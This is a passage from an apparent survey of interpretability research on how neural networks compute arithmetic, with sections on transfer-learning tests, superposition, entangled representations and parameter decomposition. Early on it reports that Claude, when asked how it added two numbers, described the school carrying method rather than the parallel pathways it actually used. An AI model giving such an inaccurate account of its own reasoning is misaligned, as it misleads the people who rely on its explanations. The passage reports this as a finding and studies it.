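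The researchers found two parallel pathways for 36 + 59. In one, features for the rough sizes of the numbers activate a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. The only number within 5 of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so combining the pathways gives the answer without carrying a digit. When the researchers prompted the model to explain how it got the answer, its output described the school method of carrying the 1.

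The researchers also intervened on Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed to 98, as if the model had added 9 + 9 in the ones place. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the answer changed to 91, not to a number ending in 2, as 6 + 6 would give.

A better test used a list of academic citations, where the feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active. The model had to give the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature for adding 6 and 9 with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the model's answer to 1998, as expected. The model evidently uses the same step for ordinary sums and for dates.

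The tracing method may make the pathways look shorter than they are. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this kind of replacement model on a small logical system whose workings are known. The replacement could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts and still match the system's behaviour, and a standard part of its training favoured such shortcuts. The interventions on Claude are therefore better evidence for separate pathways than for the number of steps in each.

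### Months, weekdays and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) compares two algorithms that Llama 3.1 8B could use to answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents the months as points on a circle, so it could use direct modular addition, moving six places round the circle from August to February. It could instead convert August to 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Both algorithms always give the same answer, but the model's internal values would differ depending on which one it used.

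| Question | Value in direct modular addition | Value in ordinary addition |
|---|---|---|
| Six months after August | February's place on the circle | 14 |
| One month after August | September's place on the circle | 9 |
| Thirteen months after August | September's place on the circle | 21 |

The model answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of those with a larger sum. Accuracy dropped similarly for hours and weekdays. This was a first hint that the model might not be adding by moving round a circle, since that should be no harder when the route passes December.

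The researchers used distributed alignment search to find subspaces for the starting month, the number of months added and the answer. They did the same for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. Each subspace had at most 16 dimensions within the 4,096-dimensional activation at the prompt's final token. The table shows the interchange intervention accuracy on unseen pairs of prompts, just before and just after the feed-forward part of layer 18.

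| Task | Starting value, before | Amount added, before | Answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The score for the starting month fell by about 80 points after this layer, so the layer apparently combines the two inputs. But both algorithms contain all three variables, so these scores show where the model combines the inputs but not which algorithm it uses. The low scores for ordinary addition mean that its two inputs were harder to separate.

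To choose between the algorithms, the team copied activity from one task to another, using the answer subspaces of both. When they copied it from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the sum before reduction modulo 12, such as 14 for six months after August, more than 60% of the time, counting cases where it added an extra 100. The model never named a month. Questions with sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers even though the answer to both is September. Direct modular addition can't easily explain this, because it would give both questions the same internal value.

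Copying also showed where some mistakes arise. Among month questions that the model had answered wrongly, 63% of the interventions still gave the correct sum. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. Copying in the other direction, from 6 + 8 into a month question, should produce "February". This kind of copying gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time in all three cyclic tasks, and for months it was about as accurate as the unaltered model.

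Probes found a circle of months at the month's own token throughout the network. At the final token, where the addition happens, they couldn't reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, well after the sum had appeared. Someone who looked only at the geometry of the months might therefore have chosen the wrong algorithm. But the search covered only the five strongest principal components, so it could have missed a weaker circle, and the copying experiments are better evidence.

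The team also trained probes on ordinary addition to read waves that vary with the sum, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Changing these waves to match a different sum usually changed the model's predicted months, weekdays and hours as expected. But they had to make the waves ten times larger than normal, and the method largely failed on some prompts.

Finally, they identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's total, that write strongly to the answer subspace for addition.

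| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 neurons active in layer 18 | The 28 neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months, adding up to 12 | 81% | 78% | 37% |
| Weekdays, adding up to 7 | 92% | 90% | 41% |
| Hours, adding up to 24 | 93% | 81% | 51% |
| Ordinary addition | 95% | 86% | 24% |

The neurons form groups, and each group is active with one of the six periods and writes to the matching wave. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and removing them made the model more likely to output a neighbouring number. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons read mainly the starting hour through one of their two weighted sums and mainly the amount added through the other. Multiplying these sums would combine the inputs, the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. In ordinary addition, though, all the neurons read both inputs through both sums.

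Together, these results are strong evidence for ordinary addition, though only in one model. The weekday transfers make sense only if Monday counts as 5, and the researchers can't explain why it would. They also did not study how the model turns 14 into February.

### Where the accounts conflict

The Llama study suggests that the helix and the narrow rules are partly two descriptions of the same neurons. Each of the 28 neurons follows a fairly simple rule, but together they produce a sum that researchers can move to another task. This is evidence against a version of the many-rules account in which the neurons never form an intermediate value. However, Nikankin and colleagues analysed neurons from 16 layers and four operations, and many of those neurons may convert a sum into an answer after layer 18 or be used in operations that work differently.

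The two pathways in Claude resemble waves with short and long periods, since one tracks the last digit and the other the approximate size. But Lindsey and colleagues describe the last-digit step as a lookup in a memorised table, whereas the helix account describes it as adding angles. Both descriptions predict the same last digit for every pair of numbers, and the studies used different models and different kinds of parts, so they don't show which description is better.

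Waves alone are weak evidence for either. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found the same periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word representations, and even in a simple count of how often each number appears in text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM on the same data. The LSTM had the stronger wave of period 10, but a linear probe could not read the last digit from its number representations. The same kind of probe scored 85 on the transformer, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. This weakens arguments that rely only on a Fourier transform, but is less of a problem for the helix and Llama studies, which also intervened.

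Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama 3 models use the same neurons for arithmetic written as equations, word problems and Python code. They found a small set of neurons common to all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The result supports a shared mechanism, but the neurons came from layers where the answer was already becoming readable. The copied activations may have contained the answer itself, in which case the test reveals little about how the model worked it out.

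*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses interchange interventions on numbers and operators, and describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

### Longer numbers

Most of this evidence concerns answers that fit in one token. A model that writes an answer in several tokens has to handle each part separately and may need a different algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma 2 9B, which gives every digit its own token, must have some extra way to put the digits together.

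*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds in models that tokenize numbers in different ways. ("Modular" here means made of separate modules.) *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studies a model that adds several numbers and writes the sum one token at a time. It describes each step using the variables of the school method: the total of the digits in that column, the carry from the column to the right and the correct digit. The model's activations cluster around ten points, one for each digit. The clusters alone don't show that the model uses the school method, because any model about to write a 7 might have similar activations each time.

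Mistakes in long sums suggest that carrying is a weak point. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models from 2025 and found that all of them became unreliable as the numbers grew longer. Most errors came from misaligning the two numbers or getting a borderline carry wrong, for example by carrying when two digits add up to 9. Together, these two kinds of error made up 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that judged carries from a rough estimate of size, like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, would be expected to make borderline mistakes, but so could a model that followed the school method and occasionally misread a column total.

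## Networks in which the methods found no algorithm

Most of the studies of arithmetic found parts of a network that affect its answers in ways an algorithm predicts, though the studies disagree about details. Morrison and colleagues, by contrast, report that decoding, RSA and weight similarity failed to recover groups of networks meant to reflect different algorithms. They had trained small networks on three tasks and grouped them with a test that doesn't look inside the network. How far the failure counts against the three methods depends on whether the groups do correspond to different algorithms.

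### Sorting networks by what they learn quickly

The test relies on an idea from psychology. In 1948, Edward Tolman observed that animals that had wandered around a maze were faster at learning routes through it, and he concluded that they had already learned a map. Similarly, a network should learn a new task faster if it can reuse some of its existing algorithm. Morrison and colleagues call a network's learning speeds across a set of new tasks its transfer learning profile.

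In the first experiment, the researchers trained 100 networks to turn x into 2x + 2 for inputs from −50 to 50. Each network had one input, three hidden layers of 8, 4 and 8 ReLU neurons, and one output. The networks started from different random weights, and the researchers retrained any that failed to learn the task. They then fine-tuned each network separately on several new mappings. The table shows how many numbers in each algorithm have to change for the first two of these mappings.

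| Starting algorithm | To produce 4x + 2 | To produce 4x + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + 2 | 4x + 2 (one change) | 4x + 4 (two changes) |
| 2(x + 1) | 4(x + 0.5) (two changes) | 4(x + 1) (one change) |

A network that doubles first should therefore learn 4x + 2 faster, and one that adds first should learn 4x + 4 faster. (In the paper's text, the second row is missing its brackets and reads 4x + 0.5 and 4x + 1, but the figure is correct.) In his earlier paper, Morrison compares the numbers in an algorithm to knobs that have to be turned. A network that had memorised each output separately would have to change every output for either mapping, so it shouldn't learn one faster than the other.

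The other five pairs had the same form, with slopes of 8, 10, 12, 16 and 20 in place of 4. The researchers counted a network as faster at one mapping in a pair if its loss on that mapping was lower in more than 60% of the batches in the first pass through the data, ignoring batches after both losses had levelled off. They attributed an algorithm to a network if at least five of the six pairs supported it. They classified 13 networks as doubling first, 54 as adding first and 33 as fitting neither.

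If each comparison were a coin flip, about 22% of networks would meet this standard, and the probability of 67 or more doing so would be below 10⁻¹³. That rules out pure noise, but the six pairs are not independent tests because they differ only in slope. Whatever makes a network learn 4x + 4 quickly will probably help it learn 8x + 8 too.

The researchers also added pairs with slopes of 32 and 64 and sorted the networks again using every set of six pairs out of the eight. On average, the results agreed about 85% of the time. Some agreement was inevitable, because any two of these sets share at least four pairs. Still, the networks clearly differ in how they learn, and the differences are fairly stable. It is harder to tell whether the networks also use different algorithms.

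### What the other methods found

The networks' accuracy did not predict their group, whether measured on the original inputs or on inputs from 50 to 150 and 500 to 600. Linear probes decoded both 2x and x + 1 perfectly from all three hidden layers.

For RSA, the researchers compared the networks' distance matrices using five measures, including Procrustes distance and centred kernel alignment. Networks in the same group were not significantly more alike than networks in different groups. Guessing a network's group from its nearest neighbours was right 65% to 74% of the time, depending on the layer, and the stated baseline was 70%. Always guessing the larger group would be right for 81% of the 67 sorted networks.

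After their neurons were matched, networks in the same group had slightly more similar weights than networks in different groups, but the difference was too small to predict a network's group reliably.

Finally, the researchers trained a linear decoder to predict from a network's 101 weights whether it doubled first, added first or fitted neither. They used 100 different splits, each with 80 networks for training and 20 for testing. The best score on any split was 0.65 (13 of 20 networks), and the next best was 0.55. Decoders with two hidden layers also reached at most 0.65. Always answering "adds first" would score 0.54 on average and probably at least 0.75 on the best of 100 splits, so the decoders learned essentially nothing.

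The decoders had little chance of doing better. The linear decoder had about 300 adjustable values and only 80 examples to learn from. Each network's neurons can also be ordered in about 39 billion equivalent ways, so it is hard to compare the weights of two networks without matching their neurons first. Morrison and colleagues accept that more networks might have helped.

The weights must contain the relevant difference in some form, though the decoder's failure shows that it is hard to find. A network's learning speed on a new task depends only on its starting weights, its learning rule and the examples it receives, and the groups were not designed to differ in the last two.

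### Why 2x and x + 1 look the same

Decoding can't separate the two variables because each is a linear function of the other. If a layer encodes the input linearly, so that w·h + b = x for its activations h, then the same layer also gives both variables:

2w·h + 2b = 2x

w·h + (b + 1) = x + 1

A linear probe on the last hidden layer always succeeds if the network has learned the task, because the output weights compute 2x + 2 from that layer. The probe can subtract 2 from that output to get 2x, or halve the output to get x + 1.

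RSA has the same problem, because for any two inputs x and x′, the distance that 2x predicts is exactly twice the distance that x + 1 predicts:

|2x − 2x′| = 2|(x + 1) − (x′ + 1)|

Morrison and colleagues did not try interchange interventions, but these could not have separated the two algorithms either. If the source input is s, the predicted output after a swap is 2s + 2 for a network that doubles first and 2(s + 1) for one that adds first. These are equal, so every swap at every location would get the same score under both hypotheses. Distributed alignment search would also have identical training examples for both, so it could not distinguish them.

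This holds whenever each variable is an invertible function of the other, linear or not, and the later steps adjust for the difference. If one algorithm stored x and another stored x³, a linear probe or RSA might match one better than the other, but swaps would give the same result for both.

Forcing the intermediate variable to 10 doesn't show which algorithm the network uses, because the result will seem to confirm whichever one the researchers assume. The two algorithms then give different outputs, 12 and 20, but researchers have to know which activations stand for 10. If they assume that the part holds 2x, they will use the activations for x = 5, and the network will output 12. If they assume that it holds x + 1, they will use those for x = 9, and it will output 20.

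The two procedures can, however, correspond to different weight settings, as they do in the two one-neuron networks from the discussion of loss barriers.

| Network | Hidden activation | Output | After doubling the first weight | After doubling the second weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the constant last | h = 2x | h + 2 | 4x + 2 | 4x + 2 |
| Adds the constant first | h = x + 1 | 2h | 4x + 2 | 4x + 4 |

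Doubling the second weight also doubles a constant added before it, but not one added after it. The transfer test might therefore reflect where a network adds its constant and which weights change most during fine-tuning. A network with several layers can divide the constant among them, for instance by adding 0.7 early and 1.3 late. The two groups would then differ only in degree.

The second row also shows a problem with counting changes, which is that the count, and so the predicted learning speed, depends on how one writes the algorithm. The network that adds first can reach 4x + 2 by changing one weight from 1 to 2, which gives 2(2x + 1). The original count was two changes because it treated the 1 multiplying x as fixed. Similarly, 2x + 2 becomes 4x + 4 in one change if doubling the final result is allowed.

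### Whether these are two algorithms at all

Under the 2023 theory of causal abstraction by Geiger and colleagues, the two algorithms seem to count as one. The theory defines a translation between causal models that pairs every complete setting of one model's variables with exactly one setting of the other's. Models related in this way are equivalent descriptions of the same causal system. Here the translation replaces the intermediate variable u = 2x with v = u/2 + 1. This gives v = x + 1 and changes the output rule from u + 2 to 2v, which turns the first algorithm into the second. Interventions also translate. Setting v to 10 is the same as setting u to 18, and both give an output of 20.

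Even so, someone doing the sum on paper would perform different operations in a different order. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no single definition of sameness suits every purpose. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which can get the same remainders by division or by repeated subtraction. Subtraction takes more steps, which matters to a programmer, but mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm.

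Blass and colleagues also describe chains of small changes that turn one algorithm into an apparently different one. Quicksort, a sorting method, begins by choosing an item and dividing the rest into those above and below it. It can choose the median of three items, of five, and so on up to the whole list, when finding the median is almost as much work as sorting. No single step seems to create a new algorithm. Gradually moving the constant in 2x + 2 from the end of a network to the beginning raises the same difficulty.

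I see no difference between the two candidates that the causal model can capture when explaining how a network with fixed weights produces its answers. Learning speed may justify distinguishing them for other purposes. The first experiment is therefore poor evidence that parts-based methods miss algorithms, because the candidates don't differ in any way that those methods measure.

### Joint and separate detectors in image classifiers

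The other two experiments are a better test, because their candidate algorithms have variables that are not interchangeable. In the second experiment, Morrison and colleagues created 100,000 images of squares, circles, ellipses and capsules that varied in colour, background, area and orientation. They assigned two of the shapes a value of 1 and the other two a value of −1, and scaled the other variables to run from −1 to 1. The correct label was 1 if

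shape × (object colour + background colour + area) > 0

and 0 otherwise. There are six ways to assign the values to the shapes, and the researchers trained ten convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, on each.

A network could find the shape's value with a joint detector, which responds to both shapes in a group without distinguishing them, or it could detect each shape separately and give both the same value. A network with separate detectors should quickly learn a new grouping of the shapes, since it only has to reassign their values. A network with a joint detector would first have to learn to tell apart the shapes within a group, so it should learn a new grouping more slowly than a task that keeps the groups but reverses the effect of another variable, such as area.

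The third experiment used the same method on images of three-dimensional objects, with a non-linear rule that multiplied pairs of the other variables and added the products.

| Experiment | Joint detectors | Separate detectors | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional shapes | 29 | 24 | 7 |
| Three-dimensional shapes | 20 | 36 | 4 |

Again, the other methods did not recover the groups. RSA showed no significant difference, and weight similarity showed only a slight one. Probes identified the individual shapes about equally well in both groups. *Using transfer learning to identify a neural network's algorithm* (Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters, 2025), an earlier conference abstract, reports a similar result for networks that classified ellipses and suggests that the parts may be too entangled to find.

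The probe result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network with a joint detector may still contain information that distinguishes a square from a circle without ever using it, just as the sentence classifiers in an earlier section retained the tense of verbs. Interchange interventions could test whether the network uses this information. Suppose squares and circles are in the same group, the base image shows a square, and the source image shows a circle. A network with separate detectors has one variable for "is it a square?" and another for "is it a circle?" Replacing only the first variable with its value from the source image changes it from "yes" to "no", while the second stays at "no". The network should then treat the shape as belonging to the other group and flip its label. A joint detector has a single variable with the same value for both images, so swapping it should change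 nothing.

The groups may also have another explanation. A circle looks more like an ellipse than like a square, so some groupings are probably easier to learn than others. How quickly a network learns a new grouping could then depend on which shapes it first learned to group, as well as on how it detects them. Testing networks built to have one kind of detector or the other would show whether the transfer test can distinguish the two kinds, but none of the three experiments had an independent standard like this.

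### One network, two learning rules

Morrison and colleagues examined one network whose workings were known, because they had set its weights by hand. It multiplies x by one weight and adds another, and both weights are 2. Judging by its parts, it doubles first. They then trained it on the new mappings with two learning rules. The first was ordinary gradient descent on the squared error. The second also penalised the absolute difference between the two weights.

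With the first rule, the network learned 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, because only one weight had to change. With the second, it learned 4x + 4 faster. The weights for 4x + 4 are 4 and 4, so the penalty can stay at zero, but the weights for 4x + 2 are 4 and 2, which the penalty pulls together. The transfer test therefore gives 2x + 2 as the network's algorithm under the first rule and 2(x + 1) under the second, although the network starts with the same weights and processes every input in the same way.

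Morrison and colleagues offer two readings of their results. The first is that parts-based methods are the best guide to a network's real algorithm. If so, there is no reason yet to think that the transfer test is reliable, although future methods might find parts that match the test's groups. The second is that the transfer learning profile itself determines the algorithm, and a network can implement an algorithm without having any parts that correspond to its steps. The algorithm would then depend on the learning rule. Morrison accepted this dependence in 2024, along with dependence on the training data, and argued that it is less objectionable than it first appears.

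The second reading would let researchers attribute algorithms to many more networks, and they would not have to treat the algorithms of cognitive science as useful fictions. But it changes what an algorithm explains. Two copies of the handcrafted network with different learning rules would have different algorithms even if nobody trained them again. Since both copies produce their current answers in the same way, their algorithms could not explain how they produce those answers. Researchers also can't apply the test to a network that can't learn, and it may need too much training to be practical for the largest language models.

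Learning speed can vary for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 using various learning rules. All the networks that generalised used the same Fourier-based algorithm. With ordinary training, the computation was concentrated in the equivalent of about 154 of the first hidden layer's 256 neurons. When the researchers gave every neuron a learning signal of the same size, the computation spread across the equivalent of about 254. The concentrated networks then learned subtraction about twice as fast as the spread-out ones, largely by using neurons they had hardly used for addition.

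This doesn't directly refute the transfer test, because Morrison and colleagues compare one network's speeds on two tasks, and an equal advantage on both would cancel out. But spare neurons may help more with one task than the other, and the test can't separate their effect from the algorithm's.

### Other tests based on adaptation

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, also study networks by training them on new tasks, but they measure what a network learns instead of how fast it learns. They start with a proposed state behind the data, such as the board in a game of Othello. They assign each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled examples, and look at its predictions for other games. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. If the network generalises according to the board, two lists of moves that lead to the same board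 should get the same prediction, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones.

The table gives the results for a transformer trained to predict Othello moves and for one that started the new tasks with random weights. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the predictions carry no information about the board.

| Transformer | Same prediction for the same board | Different predictions for different boards |
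|---|---|---|
| Trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Random starting weights | 0.708 | 0.843 |

Training on Othello did not improve either score. Further tests suggested that the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. Yet in similar networks, probes could read the board, and editing the network's representation of it changed the predicted moves. Both findings can be true, because a network may use the board to choose legal moves without relying on it when it learns something new from a few examples. Morrison and colleagues' experiments showed the reverse disagreement, in which the adaptation test found a distinction and the parts-based methods did not.

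The two adaptation tests can also distinguish different things. Vafa and colleagues point out that their test depends only on whether two inputs share a state, so it ignores differences between equivalent descriptions. It would not distinguish 2x from x + 1, because two inputs have the same value of 2x exactly when they have the same value of x + 1.

In their best-known experiment, they trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. But when they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces, it did badly. They then searched for a formula that described its force predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They found five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law. They concluded that the network had learned separate rules of thumb instead of a single physical law.

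*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to how the network received its data. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins with unrelated starting vectors, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. A linear probe of the trained network's vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training to make predictions more stable, and varied how many past positions they could use.

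They then probed for two kinds of variable. A network that follows Newton's method should compute the force on the planet, while one that follows Kepler's should fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue the curve. The table shows the best probe R² from any layer.

| Variable | Network given 2 positions | Network given 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

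Decoding could distinguish these networks because the force and the ellipse's measurements are not linear functions of each other, unlike 2x and x + 1. However, the evidence is only correlational, and both variables could be decoded fairly well from both networks. Liu and colleagues did not intervene on either variable to check that the networks use it, or test whether the networks that encode force more precisely adapt better to new physics problems.

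## Why entangled parts are hard to separate

A search can miss a step that the network carries out, because the part responsible is entangled with others and researchers can't read or change it alone. Morrison and colleagues suggested that this might explain their own failed searches. Different forms of entanglement cause problems for different methods.

| Form of entanglement | Example | Methods that fail | Methods that may work |
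|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron serves several variables | Two neurons that hold a + b and a − b | Matching single neurons to variables | Linear probes, and swaps after rotating the layer |
| A layer holds more features than it has dimensions | Three features in two neurons | Swaps after any rotation, because there are too few coordinates | Linear probes, with some errors |
| A value lies along a curve | Hours arranged in a circle | Linear regression, and swaps along one direction | Swaps of the whole subspace that contains the curve |
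| Several heads or layers share one step | Attention heads that together look back at recent words | Searching one head or layer at a time | Searching them together |
| Another part duplicates the step or takes it over | Two neurons that hold the same carried digit | Removing or swapping one part at a time | Changing all the copies together |

A neuron that encodes several variables is the easiest case, since a rotation can separate them if the layer has enough dimensions. A variable encoded along a curve is often manageable too. Suppose two coordinates place the hours 0 to 11 at equal distances round a circle. Together they determine the hour exactly, but the best linear regression on them explains only 63% of its variance, because 11 lies next to 0. Swapping both coordinates works, but swapping only one usually gives a point off the circle. Separation is harder when several values are encoded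 non-linearly in the same dimensions, so that no subspace contains only one of them.

Backup parts make a step look unimportant. Suppose two neurons both hold a carried digit and the next layer uses the larger of their activations. Removing just one neuron, or changing its 1 to a 0, changes nothing. Researchers would have to change both, but a layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs to try. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found signs of such redundancy in a small language model. For some prompts, a few neurons were enough to reproduce the model's prediction, yet removing them left much of the predicted word's probability intact. Other pathways must have supported the same word, either all along or only after the removal.

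### Three features in two dimensions

Storing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition. Researchers had suspected for some time that networks do this, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in networks small enough to analyse. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a quotation mark. Their networks squeeze a list of features x into a smaller layer h and then try to recover it:

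h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction, adds a constant and applies ReLU.

Three features in two dimensions can't all have perpendicular directions, but their directions can be 120° apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5, which is called interference. The table shows the readings when b is zero and active features have the value 1.

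| Active features | Activations | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

ReLU removes all interference when only one feature is active, so errors appear only when features occur together. The arrangement therefore works well for sparse features, which are rarely active. If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, two or more coincide on only 0.7% of inputs, and the squared error, summed over the features, averages 0.004. Giving two features a dimension each and always guessing the average for the third would instead produce an error of 0.048. If each feature is active half the time, superposition does worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.25 for the alternative. Adjusting b narrows that gap but does not close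 it.

The ReLU is essential. Without it, the three-way arrangement would have an error of 0.079 even for the rare features. Elhage and colleagues explain this with a formula for linear networks, whose loss is roughly

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the second sum covers every pair of different features. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions interfere. In a linear network, the interference always costs at least as much as an extra feature is worth.

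Trained networks behaved as this reasoning predicts. With two dimensions for five features, a network stored only the two most important features when all five were always active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Larger layers can store many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues caution that it's very unclear how far these results apply to real networks.

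Superposition interferes with interventions more than with probes. In the three-feature layer, a linear probe can detect feature 1 on almost every input. But suppose the base contains only feature 2 and the source contains only feature 1. Replacing the base's coordinate along feature 1's direction with the source's gives the activations (1, 0.87). The reading of feature 1 is now 1, as intended, but the reading of feature 2 falls from 1 to 0.25. No rotation avoids this, because two coordinates can't hold three values that vary independently.

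### Computing in superposition

Superposition can affect how a network computes as well as how it stores features. Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can compute with superposed features without unpacking them first, at least in simple cases such as finding the absolute values of several numbers. They suggested that trained networks may be noisy simulations of much larger networks in which each feature has its own neuron and there are few connections between neurons.

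If so, the compressed network should contain connections that the larger one would lack. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* looked for these in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. The researchers replaced its neurons with more interpretable features, then calculated the direct effect of each token, position and feature on the others and on the output. This gave about 331 million weights. The largest weight from the token "IN" to the output favoured "utions", although "utions" never followed "IN" in the training data. This weight could only make predictions worse. It exists because so many connections have to share the model's 256 dimensions.

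The size of a weight was therefore a poor guide to its role. Measuring its effect on the model's output worked better, and the researchers could delete the 70% of weights with the least effect while raising the loss by only 0.01. But by a rough estimate, the helpful weights outnumbered all the weights in the original model, so removing interference did not uncover a small algorithm. The researchers suspect that better features would give a simpler result.

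Neurons may also be less entangled than this suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described about as compactly using its feed-forward neurons as using features from sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to reconstruct activations from a few directions in a large set.

### The same picture from different parts

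Entanglement may also result from how a network learned its task. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running a network on every pixel draws the whole picture, and plotting one neuron's activation at every pixel shows everything that neuron does.

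One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. Kumar and colleagues trained the other by gradient descent to copy the skull, using the same architecture but starting from random weights, and the two pictures look identical.

The skull is almost symmetric, so an efficient algorithm would work out one side and reuse the result for the other. The Picbreeder network seems to do this, as symmetric patterns appear in its early layers. Different neurons in it correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show disorderly patches, and the two sides don't become symmetric until the output layer. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network changed the height of the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. Changing single weights in the trained network distorted the whole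 picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because the pieces interfere with one another.

One objection is that the trained network might look orderly after a rotation. Kumar and colleagues reply that its principal components also look disorderly, and that moving all the weights in random directions still distorts its picture more than it distorts the Picbreeder network's. This makes it less likely that a simple rotation would reveal order, but principal components can miss a weak pattern, and a network with a symmetric variable may still be fragile. Training a probe or a rotation to find the symmetry would be a more direct test.

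The networks were also produced in very different ways. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a follow-up, explains that Picbreeder favours networks whose variations people find appealing, whereas gradient descent rewards only an accurate copy. The comparison therefore shows that a network with entangled parts can produce a perfect output, but it doesn't show that ordinary training always entangles them. Gradient descent also produced the modular addition and pair-matching networks, whose parts researchers could find.

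Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. In one of their examples, GPT-3, a model from 2020, added 3, 2 and 4 correctly when counting stationery but got 10 when counting birds. This is weak evidence about the model's internal parts, and they accept that such errors can disappear in larger models. They argue that the fracture could remain even then, because the trained skull network's output shows no sign of it either.

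### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition tries to separate a network's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each table of weights as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads activity along one direction, V_c, and writes its result along another, U_c. A layer can have more subcomponents than dimensions, so the method can handle superposition. In the three-feature network, W splits into one subcomponent for each feature, and an input that contains only feature 2 needs only one subcomponent.

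To find out which subcomponents an input needs, the method trains a small function to give each one a causal importance, g_c, between 0 and 1. It then runs the network with each subcomponent multiplied by

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while one with an importance of 0 may shrink by any amount. Training has three aims: the subcomponents should add up to the original weights, the network should still give its original output after the random cuts, and the importances should be as low as possible.

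The cuts are random because removing everything judged unimportant at once can be misleading. If one subcomponent adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so both would look unimportant. Random cuts usually shrink them by different amounts, which changes the output and shows that they matter.

Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of every small network they tested, including one with superposition. An earlier version of their method needed as much memory for each component as for the whole network, and its users had to guess in advance how many components an input would need. The new version avoids both problems, but each of its subcomponents covers only one weight matrix, so researchers still have to group them into larger parts. That was easy in these tests because the researchers already knew the mechanisms.

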